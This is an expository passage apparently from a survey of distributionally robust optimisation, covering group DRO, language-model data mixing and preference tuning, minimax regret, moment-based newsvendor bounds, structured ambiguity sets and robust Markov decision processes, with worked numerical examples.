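A KL limit also stops the adversary from producing outcomes that never occur under P, even if its generative model could. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, remove this restriction by instead keeping the adversary's training loss on the original data below a threshold. Their adversary is an image or time-series generator, such as a diffusion model. The threshold caps the KL divergence of P from the generator's distribution, and this direction of the divergence allows unseen outcomes. They report that their method performs better on shifted data than earlier methods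 with generative adversaries.

Even with the cap, the set is plausible only if the generator tends to produce plausible outcomes. A generator that copied the original data 90% of the time and produced nonsense the other 10% would still have a divergence of at most 0.105.

Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) also object, in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that a training loss is an average over all situations, so it may be a poor guide to the one in which someone has to decide. Their method takes samples from any existing generator for the situation at hand, for example possible demand for a product on a particular day. The adversary is a second generator, whose type the user chooses. A smoothed transport cost, the Sinkhorn divergence, limits how far its samples may be from the originals. Compared with decisions based on the original generator alone, the robust ones cut excess inventory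 costs in rare situations by 60% and halved collisions in a navigation task. As with the other neural adversaries, the search for the worst case may stop at a local peak, so the method doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the loss.

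## How can known groups define the set?

A user who can't write a shift function may still be able to name the groups in the data, such as hospitals, age bands or sources of text. The uncertainty set can then contain every mixture of those groups. Only the groups' shares of the population change, while the distribution inside each group stays the same. If P_g is the distribution of group g and q_g is its share, the set is

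$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\textstyle\sum_g q_g P_g:\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}$$

The loss under a mixture is the average of the groups' losses, weighted by their shares. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so in the worst case everyone belongs to the group with the highest loss. In the patient example, the diagnostic model's average loss is 0.462 for sick patients and 0.235 for healthy ones, so the worst case is a hospital where everyone is sick.

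### Limiting the shares

Few hospitals have only sick patients, so a user may want to limit how far the shares can move. Hu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a repair for the problem they had proved, that a ball of free reweightings leads back to the ordinary classifier. Their adversary must give everyone in a group the same weight, and an f-divergence limits the change in the shares. For a chi-squared limit δ that isn't too large, the worst-case loss is

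$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2}$$

where R is the overall loss, R_g is the loss in group g and p_g is the group's usual share. The second square root is the standard deviation of the loss between groups, so a model that treats all groups alike has nothing to fear from a change in their shares.

When the groups are sick and healthy patients, this standard deviation is 0.1135. A δ of 0.16 lets the share of sick patients rise to 70%, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.3485 + 0.4 × 0.1135 = 0.394. The next table compares this result with those for other limits and for a finer grouping that also splits patients by whether they were tested.

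| Limit on the shares | Two groups (disease status) | Four groups (disease status and test order) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.462 | 0.900 |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 0.16 | 0.394 | 0.457 |
| No group more than a third more common | 0.386 | 0.431 |

With four groups, the set is the joint ball from the earlier examples. Grouping restricts the adversary only if each group includes both people the model works well for and people it works badly for.

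Judging classifiers by their worst-group error can also change which one looks best. Of the two classifiers compared earlier, model A has the lower ordinary error rate. But its error rate among sick patients is 27%, against 20% for model B, so model B has the lower worst-group error.

Hu and colleagues let the user choose the groups. They suggest grouping by the label itself, by subtypes of a label (such as types A, B and C of flu), or by the time and place of data collection. On the same twelve tasks as before, with the KL limit now on the groups' shares, group-based training had the lowest worst-case error on eleven. On the Adult dataset, worst-case error was 19.1%, compared with 30.4% for ordinary training, but error without any shift rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. This increase was sometimes much larger. On one letter-recognition task, error without a shift almost doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%,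 while worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%. The researchers tested against the same uncertainty set they had trained for, so these results are not evidence about other shifts.

### Training a neural network for its worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put no limit on the shares and trained neural networks directly on the worst group's loss. This method is known as group DRO. They formed groups by combining the label with an attribute that is a misleading clue to it:

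- Waterbirds contains photographs of birds that the researchers pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- In CelebA, gender is the misleading clue to hair colour. Only 1,387 of the training images show blond men.
- In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can learn to rely on them.

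Training updates the group weights and the model in turn:

1. Give every group the same weight q_g.
2. Pick a group at random, and then an example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η is a step size. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the example, scaled by q_g.

Suppose there are two groups, η is 0.1, and the losses stay at 0.9 in one group and 0.3 in the other. After 50 examples from each, the weight of the group with the higher loss grows from 50% to about 95%. In practice the model improves on that group as it gains weight, so the weight grows more slowly. The method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

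A large neural network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so the adversary can barely raise the loss by focusing on any one group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore needed regularisation, which stops a model from fitting the training data perfectly. They used either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training, then for group DRO.

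| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

Regularisation alone lowered the worst group's accuracy on both image datasets. When a network can't fit all its training data, training on the average loss makes it fit the larger groups at the expense of the smallest ones.

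Small groups also overfit more. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. One correction adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. This raised accuracy in the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

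### Is simple reweighting enough?

A developer could leave out the adversary and sample every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO after tuning each method. The table again gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

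On the two image datasets, equal sampling gives most of the improvement, and the remaining differences are not much larger than the margins of error. On MultiNLI it does worse than ordinary training, because it overemphasises the rare group at the expense of the others, even though a group's size doesn't determine how hard it is to learn.

If the loss is convex, some fixed set of group weights gives the group DRO solution, but finding those weights means solving the DRO problem first. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sampling groups equally is still a sensible first attempt because it is simple, and group DRO is worth the extra effort when groups differ in difficulty as well as size.

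### Topics and data mixtures for language models

A language model trained on text about many topics may do worse on the one topic its users care about. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, measured this effect with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. With the same number of reviews but enough news added to make up 90% of the training text, the perplexity rose to 43.

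Topic CVaR applies the density ratio cap to whole topics instead of single sentences. With β = 0.2, a topic that makes up 10% of the text can rise to 50%.

With the usual loss, the adversary would pick the wrong topic, because news is harder to predict than restaurant reviews and even a perfect model has a higher loss on news. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, which they get from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before.

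They sorted sentences into ten topics automatically, without labels showing which came from Yelp. On the mixture with 10% reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity by 5.5 points on Yelp reviews and by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which weren't in the training text. When the researchers removed the topics and let the adversary choose any sentences, perplexity rose above 80, because the worst sentences were mostly garbled. Without the correction for unavoidable loss, training concentrated almost entirely on news.

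The formal guarantee doesn't cover the main result. Training was unstable for small β, so Oren and colleagues used β = 0.2 even when reviews were only 10% of the text. In that case, a test set of only reviews lies outside the uncertainty set. The method still helped, presumably because the set included shifts towards more reviews.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose training data instead of to train the final model. Their groups are the sources of text, which they call domains:

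1. Train a small reference model on the usual mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO. The loss for each domain is the amount by which the second model does worse than the reference, counting only the words on which it does worse.
3. Average the domain weights over the whole of that training.
4. Train a large model on text sampled with those weights.

They tested this on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, using small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific preprints fell from 11% to 0.4%. The large model had lower perplexity than the ordinary model on all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their share. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and reading tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it matched the ordinary model's accuracy after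 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Choosing the mixture took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model.

The gains may appear everywhere because very predictable text needs few examples and extra examples help little with very unpredictable text, so the extra web text helps overall. But the mixture depends on the small model. When the small model had one billion parameters instead of 280 million, DoReMi gave more weight to a different collection of web text and the large model improved less. The billion-parameter group DRO model was also worse than an ordinary one on every domain. Xie and colleagues suspect that the group DRO optimiser works less well at larger scales.

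### Whose preferences should a language model follow?

Developers often tune language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If most of the people come from one group, the model mainly learns that group's preferences.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of the worst-off group instead. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, which more often stands for the unrelated Group Relative Policy Optimization.) Each prompt identifies the group the model is answering for, and the group weights are updated with the same exponential rule as in group DRO. They used a variant of DPO to tune Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan.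 The robust version gave more weight to two countries whose preferences the model was already bad at predicting, which improved accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. In their simulations, reweighting by group size came closest to matching the method when groups differed only in size. It had no effect when groups were the same size but had different preferences.

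Other recent alignment methods use divergence or Wasserstein sets without named groups. Dong's (2026) survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version of DPO with a Wasserstein or KL set as its example for alignment. The method in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) splits the model's own responses at words where the model's predictions were uncertain, and an adversary reweights the resulting segments. The adversary raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 2.7 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with the same training without it. But on LiveCodeBench, ordinary fine-tuning did just as well (40.5%), and a slower reinforcement-learning method did slightly better (40.9%).

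Free reweighting brings back the problem of outliers, since a mislabelled pair of answers can have a very high loss. In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep a KL set but first multiply each example's loss by an estimate of how closely the example resembles answers people prefer. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised DPO's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4%. With Mistral-7B the gain was only 0.6 points, and an existing method for noisy labels did better (77.8% against 75.4%).

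*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for prompts that work well on the worst mixture of tasks, so the tasks act as groups. Average accuracy over 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%. For rewriting sentences in a formal style, Li reports a gain of 25 to 30 points in the abstract but a rise from 63% to 68% in the results section, so the larger figure may be unreliable.

The main experiments in these papers don't include a method that uses named human groups, so they can't settle whether an alignment team should collect group labels.

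### What if the groups are costly or wrong?

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for the people who later use the model. Some labels take little effort to collect, because a hospital already records where and when it treated each patient. Clustering can replace other labels. In the Yelp experiment, topics found automatically did almost as well as the true sources. But clustering by topic works only if the model's errors vary by topic. On CelebA, Michel and colleagues' best method without group labels in training did much worse than one that had them.

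A wrong grouping is harder to notice. Suppose the user groups patients by disease status and sets the chi-squared limit to 0.16. The bound of 0.394 holds for the hospital where 70% of patients are sick, but it fails at the hospital that tests only half of its sick patients, where the loss is 0.4175. Testing fewer sick patients changes the distribution within a group, which the set does not allow. Also grouping patients by whether a test was ordered would cover that hospital and raise the bound to 0.457.

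Dividing the data into more groups leaves fewer examples in each, which limits how fine the groups can be. Xie and colleagues warn that with very fine domains, DRO can put all its weight on a handful of the worst examples. Extra experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that worst-group accuracy can stay high even with imperfect groups. A separate problem is that no mixture of known hospitals can represent a hospital unlike any in the data. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) therefore treats the observed groups as a sample from a larger population of groups, and aims to protect the unobserved ones too.

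### What if the hardest group is only the noisiest?

Some groups have a high loss because nobody could predict their outcomes well. Group DRO then concentrates on a group it can't help and neglects others it could. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to minimise the worst-case regret instead. A model's regret under a distribution Q is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves there:

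$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]-\inf_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta')]\Big\}$$

In their example, a model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. In one group the number is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best possible prediction has an expected loss of 0.25. The model can choose between only two predictions.

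| Guess | Loss, constant group | Loss, noisy group | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO gives 0.6, which lowers the loss in the noisy group by 0.03 and raises it in the other group by 0.21. Minimising the worst-case regret gives 0.3.

Minimising worst-case regret also reverses the choice between the original diagnostic model and its rival. Over the three hospitals in the first section, DRO selected the rival, whose loss is 0.4 everywhere. But the rival's regret reaches 0.0515 at the home hospital, while the original model's regret is highest at the hospital that tests less, where its loss is 0.0175 above the rival's.

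Minimising worst-case regret can also lead to a bad choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two groups. The first model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, the second has losses of slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4, and the third has losses of 0 and 1. Regret is measured against the best model for each group, so the first model's regret is 0.5 in both groups, while the second model's regret in the first group is slightly above 0.5. Minimising the worst-case regret therefore selects the first model. DRO more sensibly selects the second, which is almost as good in the first group and far better in the other.

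Later work has applied the idea where noise differs between sources of data. Minimising the worst-case loss across study sites can overfit to a few noisy ones, according to *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024). *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) reports that, with unlimited data, changing the noise level in any group doesn't affect the minimax-regret solution for squared error.

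The lowest achievable loss in each group is unknown, so the developer has to estimate it. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) do this for patients grouped by which medical tests they had. They fit several kinds of model to each group and measure the loss on patients not used to fit or choose the models. They then subtract a margin for sampling error, because too high an estimate would make a badly served group look as if it had no room for improvement. On three medical datasets, their method reduced the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods. Part of that gain may come from another feature of the method, which shares information between groups with no tests in common.

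A model can have zero regret on patients with few tests and still often be wrong about them. More training won't reduce these errors, but another test might. A hospital that must guarantee a maximum error rate also needs a bound on the loss itself, because a small regret doesn't ensure a small loss.

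## How can facts about moments, shape and cost of change be built in?

A retailer launching a new product has no past sales to reweight and no groups to mix. An expert may still know roughly how many units such products sell, how much sales vary and what range they fall in. Operations researchers have long built uncertainty sets from facts like these, and later work adds similar knowledge to Wasserstein balls.

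### Scarf's newsvendor

In Scarf's problem, a newsvendor buys q units at cost c each and sells them at price p. Unsold units are worthless. The newsvendor knows only the mean m and standard deviation σ of demand. With η = 1 − c/p for the profit margin, Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the order with the best worst-case profit as

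$$q^*=m+\frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}\quad\text{if }\eta>\frac{\sigma^2}{m^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the margin is below that threshold, the newsvendor should order nothing.

In Scarf's example, the mean and variance of demand are both 50. If a unit costs 2 dollars and sells for 10, the margin is 0.8 of the price and the order is 55.3 units. Someone who knew that demand was normally distributed would order 56 and earn only about ten cents more, on an average profit of 380 dollars.

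In the worst-case distribution for this order, demand is either 46.5, with probability 80%, or 64.1, with probability 20%. No real product has demand like this, so critics have called the method too conservative. Das and colleagues reply that the order matters in practice, not the distribution behind it. Scarf found that his orders were very close to those for normally distributed demand at margins between 5% and 95%.

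The gap grows at extreme margins. At 99%, Scarf's formula gives 84.8 units, while assuming normal demand gives 66.4. Das and colleagues explain that Scarf's order is also optimal for a particular demand distribution with infinite variance, in which huge surges are fairly common. When they mixed a small amount of surge-prone demand into a standard distribution, Scarf's order did better at high margins than the order that was optimal without the surges.

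When margins are low, the formula can give orders that are far too small. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 50 and a unit costs 6 dollars and sells for 10. The worst case is a demand of either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each unit then brings in 5 dollars on average and costs 6, so the newsvendor orders nothing. If demand followed an exponential distribution, an order of 25.5 units would earn about 47 dollars on average.

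### Facts about averages

Scarf's set is a moment set, which contains every distribution whose averages of certain functions lie within stated limits. Adding facts can tighten the bound a great deal. If the newsvendor knows only that demand averages 50 units and can't be negative, the chance that demand reaches 100 could be as high as 50%. Knowing that the variance is 50 lowers that limit to about 2%.

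Experts rarely know a mean or variance exactly. According to *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023), Scarf's rule still holds if experts know only a range for the mean and an upper limit for the variance. Lower or more variable demand makes the worst case worse, so the newsvendor applies the rule with the lowest mean and the highest variance.

Delage and Ye's *Distributionally robust optimization under moment uncertainty with application to data-driven problems* extends this to many variables at once. With μ̂ and Σ̂ for the estimated mean and covariance, their set contains every distribution that satisfies

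$$(\mathbb{E}[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma$$

The first condition keeps the true mean close to the estimate, within √γ₁ standard deviations for one variable. The second condition limits the average squared distance from the estimated mean to γ₂ times the estimated variance. For several variables, this limit has to hold in every direction. In Scarf's example with γ₁ = 0.04 and γ₂ = 1.2, mean demand can fall to 48.6, and the order drops from 55.3 to 54.3. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the estimates come from data, the user can choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

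Experts can also state the range of possible outcomes, called the support. In *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020), a newsvendor knows the mean demand, the average absolute deviation from it and the maximum demand. If the mean is 50, the deviation is 5 and the margin is 0.8, a pessimistic newsvendor orders more than 50 units only if the maximum is at most 62.5. With a higher maximum, a rare surge could account for much of the mean, so that demand is usually lower. According to the paper, results are often degenerate when the support has no limits.

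### Shape and order

Worst cases such as Scarf's put all the probability on a few separate values. An expert can exclude many of them by stating that the distribution has a single peak. As *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) explains, every single-peaked distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions. Each of these can start at the peak and extend a distance V to one side, so the adversary only has to choose how V is distributed.

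Suppose the peak is at the mean and the adversary wants outcomes at least k standard deviations away:

1. Measure V in standard deviations. A random point between 0 and V has an average square of V²/3, so V² must average 3.
2. If V is longer than k, the point lies beyond k with probability 1 − k/|V|.
3. The adversary does best with |V| = 3k/2, which the limit on V² allows with probability 4/(3k²), and V = 0 otherwise. A third of the points from the longer stretches lie beyond k, so the total probability is 4/(9k²).

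This is Gauss's inequality, which holds for k of about 1.15 or more. Without the assumption of a single peak, the limit is Chebyshev's 1/k². The table gives the highest possible probability that demand is at least three standard deviations from its mean.

| What the expert knows besides mean and variance | In either direction | Above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Symmetric | 11.1% | 5.6% |
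| Symmetric with a single peak | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Normal | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Assuming symmetry doesn't help in the first column because the worst-case distributions are already symmetric. *A Markovian Gauß Inequality for Asymmetric Deviations from the Mode* (2023) lists several bounds for single-peaked distributions that stay the same when symmetry is added. The assumption does help a newsvendor who worries only about running out.

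Even when the distribution must have a single peak, the worst case is odd, since demand equals its mean 85% of the time. *Generalized Gauss inequalities via semidefinite programming* shows that the single-peak problem can still be solved exactly when there are several variables.

An expert can also state an order between quantities, which is often easier than giving numbers. In the patient example, suppose the disease rate stays at 50% and testing rates can change without limit. The worst case is then the absurd hospital from the conditional sets, which tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, and the loss is 0.75. If the expert adds that hospitals never test healthy patients more often than sick ones, the worst hospital tests nobody, and the loss falls to 0.5. Adding this constraint doesn't require anyone to choose a radius.

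### Independence between components

The radius of a Wasserstein ball for sampling error shrinks slowly as the sample grows when there are many variables. In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) make it shrink faster for variables that an expert knows to be independent, such as the disturbances that affect separate robots. They build a small ball for each component and combine one distribution from each ball into a joint distribution.

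If each ball contains the true distribution of its component with confidence 1 − βₖ, the combined set contains the true joint distribution with confidence equal to the product of the individual confidences. Ten balls with 99.5% confidence each give 95% overall. A thousand times as many records cuts the theoretical limit on each one-variable W₁ radius by a factor of 32, compared with a factor of 2 for a single ten-variable ball.

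This set contains only distributions with independent components, and a mixture of two such distributions usually has dependent components. For example, two shops' sales may be independent within each season, but if both shops sell more in summer than in winter, their sales over the whole year are correlated. The set is therefore generally not convex, which makes the worst case harder to find.

Chaouach and colleagues also propose a larger, convex set. It starts from a nominal distribution with independent components and includes every distribution that a single transport plan can reach within a separate movement limit for each component. The components of these distributions may be slightly dependent. They can solve problems with a much wider range of loss functions over this set, and it still shrinks faster than an ordinary ball. However, the nominal distribution combines every recorded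 value of each component with every recorded value of the others, so 100 records of three components produce a million combinations.

### Separate budgets for separate regions

In an ordinary Wasserstein ball, the adversary can spend the whole transport budget in one place. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the possible outcomes into regions and give each its own budget. The budget rₖ limits the total cost of moving probability that starts in region Aₖ. Probability can still cross into another region, but the region it left has to pay for the move. For N records ẑᵢ and a distance d, the worst-case loss is

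$$\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\sum_k\lambda_k r_k+\frac1N\sum_k\sum_{\hat z_i\in A_k}\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda_k\,d(z,\hat z_i)\big]\Big\}$$

This is the ordinary Wasserstein dual with a separate penalty λₖ for each region. A user who trusts the data from one part of a city more than the data from another can give the trusted part a smaller budget.

They tested the method on a simulated city, 10 units long and 1 wide, with three regions. Two fire stations each served a different part of the city, and the aim was to minimise the average distance from each station to the incidents in its part. In each of 100 trials, they drew 100 incidents and chose the station locations using either a Wasserstein ball or the local budgets. They set both to contain the true distribution with 70% confidence. The ball's radius was 0.319, and the local budgets were 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. The budgets total 0.404,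 which is more than the ball's radius, but the adversary can't combine them.

With local budgets, the chosen location had a lower true cost in 93% of trials for one station and 68% for the other. The test suits the method because each station's cost depends only on incidents in its own area. Papagoudis and Boskos also set the budgets using a family of distributions that included the true one. They don't yet have a formula that guarantees coverage for a given number of records.

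### Putting knowledge into the transport cost

The cost of a move can be set to reflect which changes are plausible, as in transport that follows a causal graph. In the patient example, if changing a patient's test order costs 1 and changing disease status costs infinity, a budget of 0.1 gives the same bound, 0.4085, as a total variation radius of 0.1 with only testing rates allowed to change.

Other costs describe other kinds of shift. The budget in the table is always 0.1.

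| Cost of changing the test order | Cost of changing disease status | What may shift | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (also 1 to change both) | Anything | 0.4285 |
| 1 | Infinite | Testing policy | 0.4085 |
| 2 to withhold a test, 1 to add one | Infinite | Testing policy, but hospitals seldom withhold tests | 0.3985 |
| Infinite | 1 | Disease status given the test order | 0.4285 |

When withholding a test costs 2, the adversary does better by testing more healthy patients. The last row is a change in the label given the input, often called concept shift. Its bound is the same as the joint ball's because the joint adversary's best move was already to turn healthy untested patients into sick untested ones.

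These costs needn't be exact. If changing the test order costs 1, then at this budget any cost above 4/3 for changing disease status has the same effect as an infinite cost, because the adversary gains more by withholding tests.

### Classification trees with a cost for each answer

Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, apply this idea to survey data, where people's answers may change with the wording of a question or with the interviewer. A classification tree asks a short series of questions about a person, such as whether their age is above 40, and then predicts a label. For each person i and feature f, the user sets a cost γ for changing the answer by one step. The adversary can make any whole-number changes ξ that satisfy

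$$\sum_i\sum_f\gamma_{if}\,|\xi_{if}|\le B$$

Here everyone shares one budget B. Some earlier methods instead gave each person the same separate limit, so everyone's answers could be as bad as possible at once.

To set the costs, an expert states the probability ρ that an answer will stay the same. Each further step multiplies the probability by 1 − ρ, so the cost per step is log(1/(1 − ρ)). The budget for N people is −N log t, where t is between 0 and 1 and a lower t gives a larger set. With 1,000 people and t = 0.85, the budget is 162.5. The adversary can then change 70 answers by one step if the expert is 90% sure of every answer, or 177 if the expert is 60% sure.

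The costs can also reflect a known direction of change. If new wording makes a question less sensitive, people may report more of some behaviour but not less, so the user can allow only increases. The adversary can change a categorical answer only by replacing it with exactly one other category. Labels never change, so people with the same label may now give different answers. This usually alters the relation between answers and label, so it isn't covariate shift in the sense used earlier.

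Finding the worst case for a given tree is easy. For each person the tree classifies correctly, the method finds the lowest-cost change that would make the tree misclassify them, then makes these changes in increasing order of cost until the budget runs out. To train the tree, a solver proposes a candidate tree, adds its worst case as a new constraint, and repeats until no worst case lowers the accuracy below the solver's estimate.

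Justin and colleagues tested robust trees on 12 public datasets, each with 47 to 3,196 records, and varied the costs, the budget and the tree depth. They evaluated each tree on 5,000 randomly altered copies of the test data. Compared with ordinary optimal trees, the robust trees improved worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48 percentage points and average accuracy under shift by up to 4.85 points. Values of t between 0.75 and 0.9 worked best.

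At those values, however, accuracy on unaltered data fell by 5 to 10 points on average, so they suit a user who is fairly confident that answers will shift. With t = 0.5, at least half of the trees had no splits and gave everyone the same label.

The gains were similar when the researchers altered the data using probabilities that differed by up to 0.2 from those the method assumed. This suggests that the method can tolerate small errors in an expert's numbers. But all the shifts were simulated, and they followed the same type of distribution that the researchers had used to set the costs.

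### Which facts keep the problem solvable?

Delage's (2015) slides on moment sets, *Going Beyond 1st and 2nd Moment Constraints in the DRSP*, describe a conflict between capturing the available information and having an algorithm that can find the solution. The set of distributions that fit a fact is convex if every mixture of two of them also fits it, which is a useful check.

| Fact | Do mixtures still fit? |
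|---|---|
| Limits on averages, on the probability of an event or on total transport cost | Yes |
| An upper limit on the variance when the mean is unknown | No |
| Symmetry or a single peak | Yes, if everyone agrees on the location of the centre or peak |
| Independence | Usually not |
| Sick patients are tested more often than healthy ones | Yes, if the disease rate is fixed |

Mixing two distributions can raise the variance. If one shop always sells 40 units and another always sells 60, each has zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 100. Delage and Ye avoid this problem by measuring squared distance from a fixed estimate of the mean.

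When disease rates differ between hospitals, each hospital can test sick patients more often than healthy ones while the combined population shows the reverse. Suppose one hospital has 20% sick patients and tests 90% of them and 80% of the healthy. Another has 80% sick patients and tests 20% of them and 10% of the healthy. In an even mixture of the two, clinicians test 34% of sick patients and 66% of healthy ones.

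Even a convex set can be hard to work with. With a known mean and covariance, the dual problem is to find a quadratic function that is at least as large as the loss at every possible outcome. Standard solvers can handle many such problems if outcomes can take any value. But if several variables can't be negative, the function only has to be at least as large as the loss where those variables are zero or positive, which is harder to check. *Distributionally Robust Optimization under Mean-Covariance Ambiguity Set and Half-Space Support* (2023) notes that much of the research on combining a known mean and covariance with this kind of restriction relies on approximations.

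Other combinations are easier to solve. In *Distributionally robust optimization through the lens of submodularity* (2023), experts state facts about each variable and about how pairs of variables depend on each other. When outcomes are discrete, the problem becomes a linear program of manageable size. *Computationally Efficient Approximations for Distributionally Robust Optimization under Moment and Wasserstein Ambiguity*, by Cheramin, Cheng and colleagues, combines facts about moments with a Wasserstein ball to exclude pathological distributions, and solves the resulting problem approximately.

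The choice of model also affects how hard the problem is to solve. For the classification trees, the adversary's problem can be solved with little more than a sort, but choosing the best tree is a hard combinatorial problem. With t = 0.5 and a two-hour limit, 72 of the 192 runs ended with a gap of more than 50% between the best tree found and the solver's bound on what any tree could achieve.

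## How are the sets restricted when decisions are made in sequence?

A doctor treating sepsis makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the patient's condition at the next. An uncertainty set for such a problem has to cover every step. Small amounts of pessimism at each step then compound, and the worst case is often too hard to compute unless the set has a special structure.

### Markov decision processes

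A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states (such as a patient's condition), actions (such as treatments), rewards, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy assigns an action to each state. Its value is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in an uncertainty set, and the user wants the policy with the highest worst-case value. The adversary now minimises reward instead of maximising loss. For a set of arbitrary shape, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for one fixed policy, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), approximating this worst case is also NP-hard.

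The usual way out is rectangularity. A set is (s, a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, from a set 𝒫(s, a), whatever it chooses elsewhere. The best worst-case value v(s) from each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

The user starts with any guess for v, substitutes it into the right-hand side to get a new v, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to less than a hundredth of its initial size. The inner minimum is an ordinary DRO problem over next states, and the greedy method solves it for an L1 ball. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits the first efficient methods to two 2005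 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why this works. An ordinary MDP is easy to solve because the decision maker can choose an action in one state without restricting the choice in another. Rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom, so finding the worst case for a fixed policy is itself an MDP, with the adversary as the decision maker.

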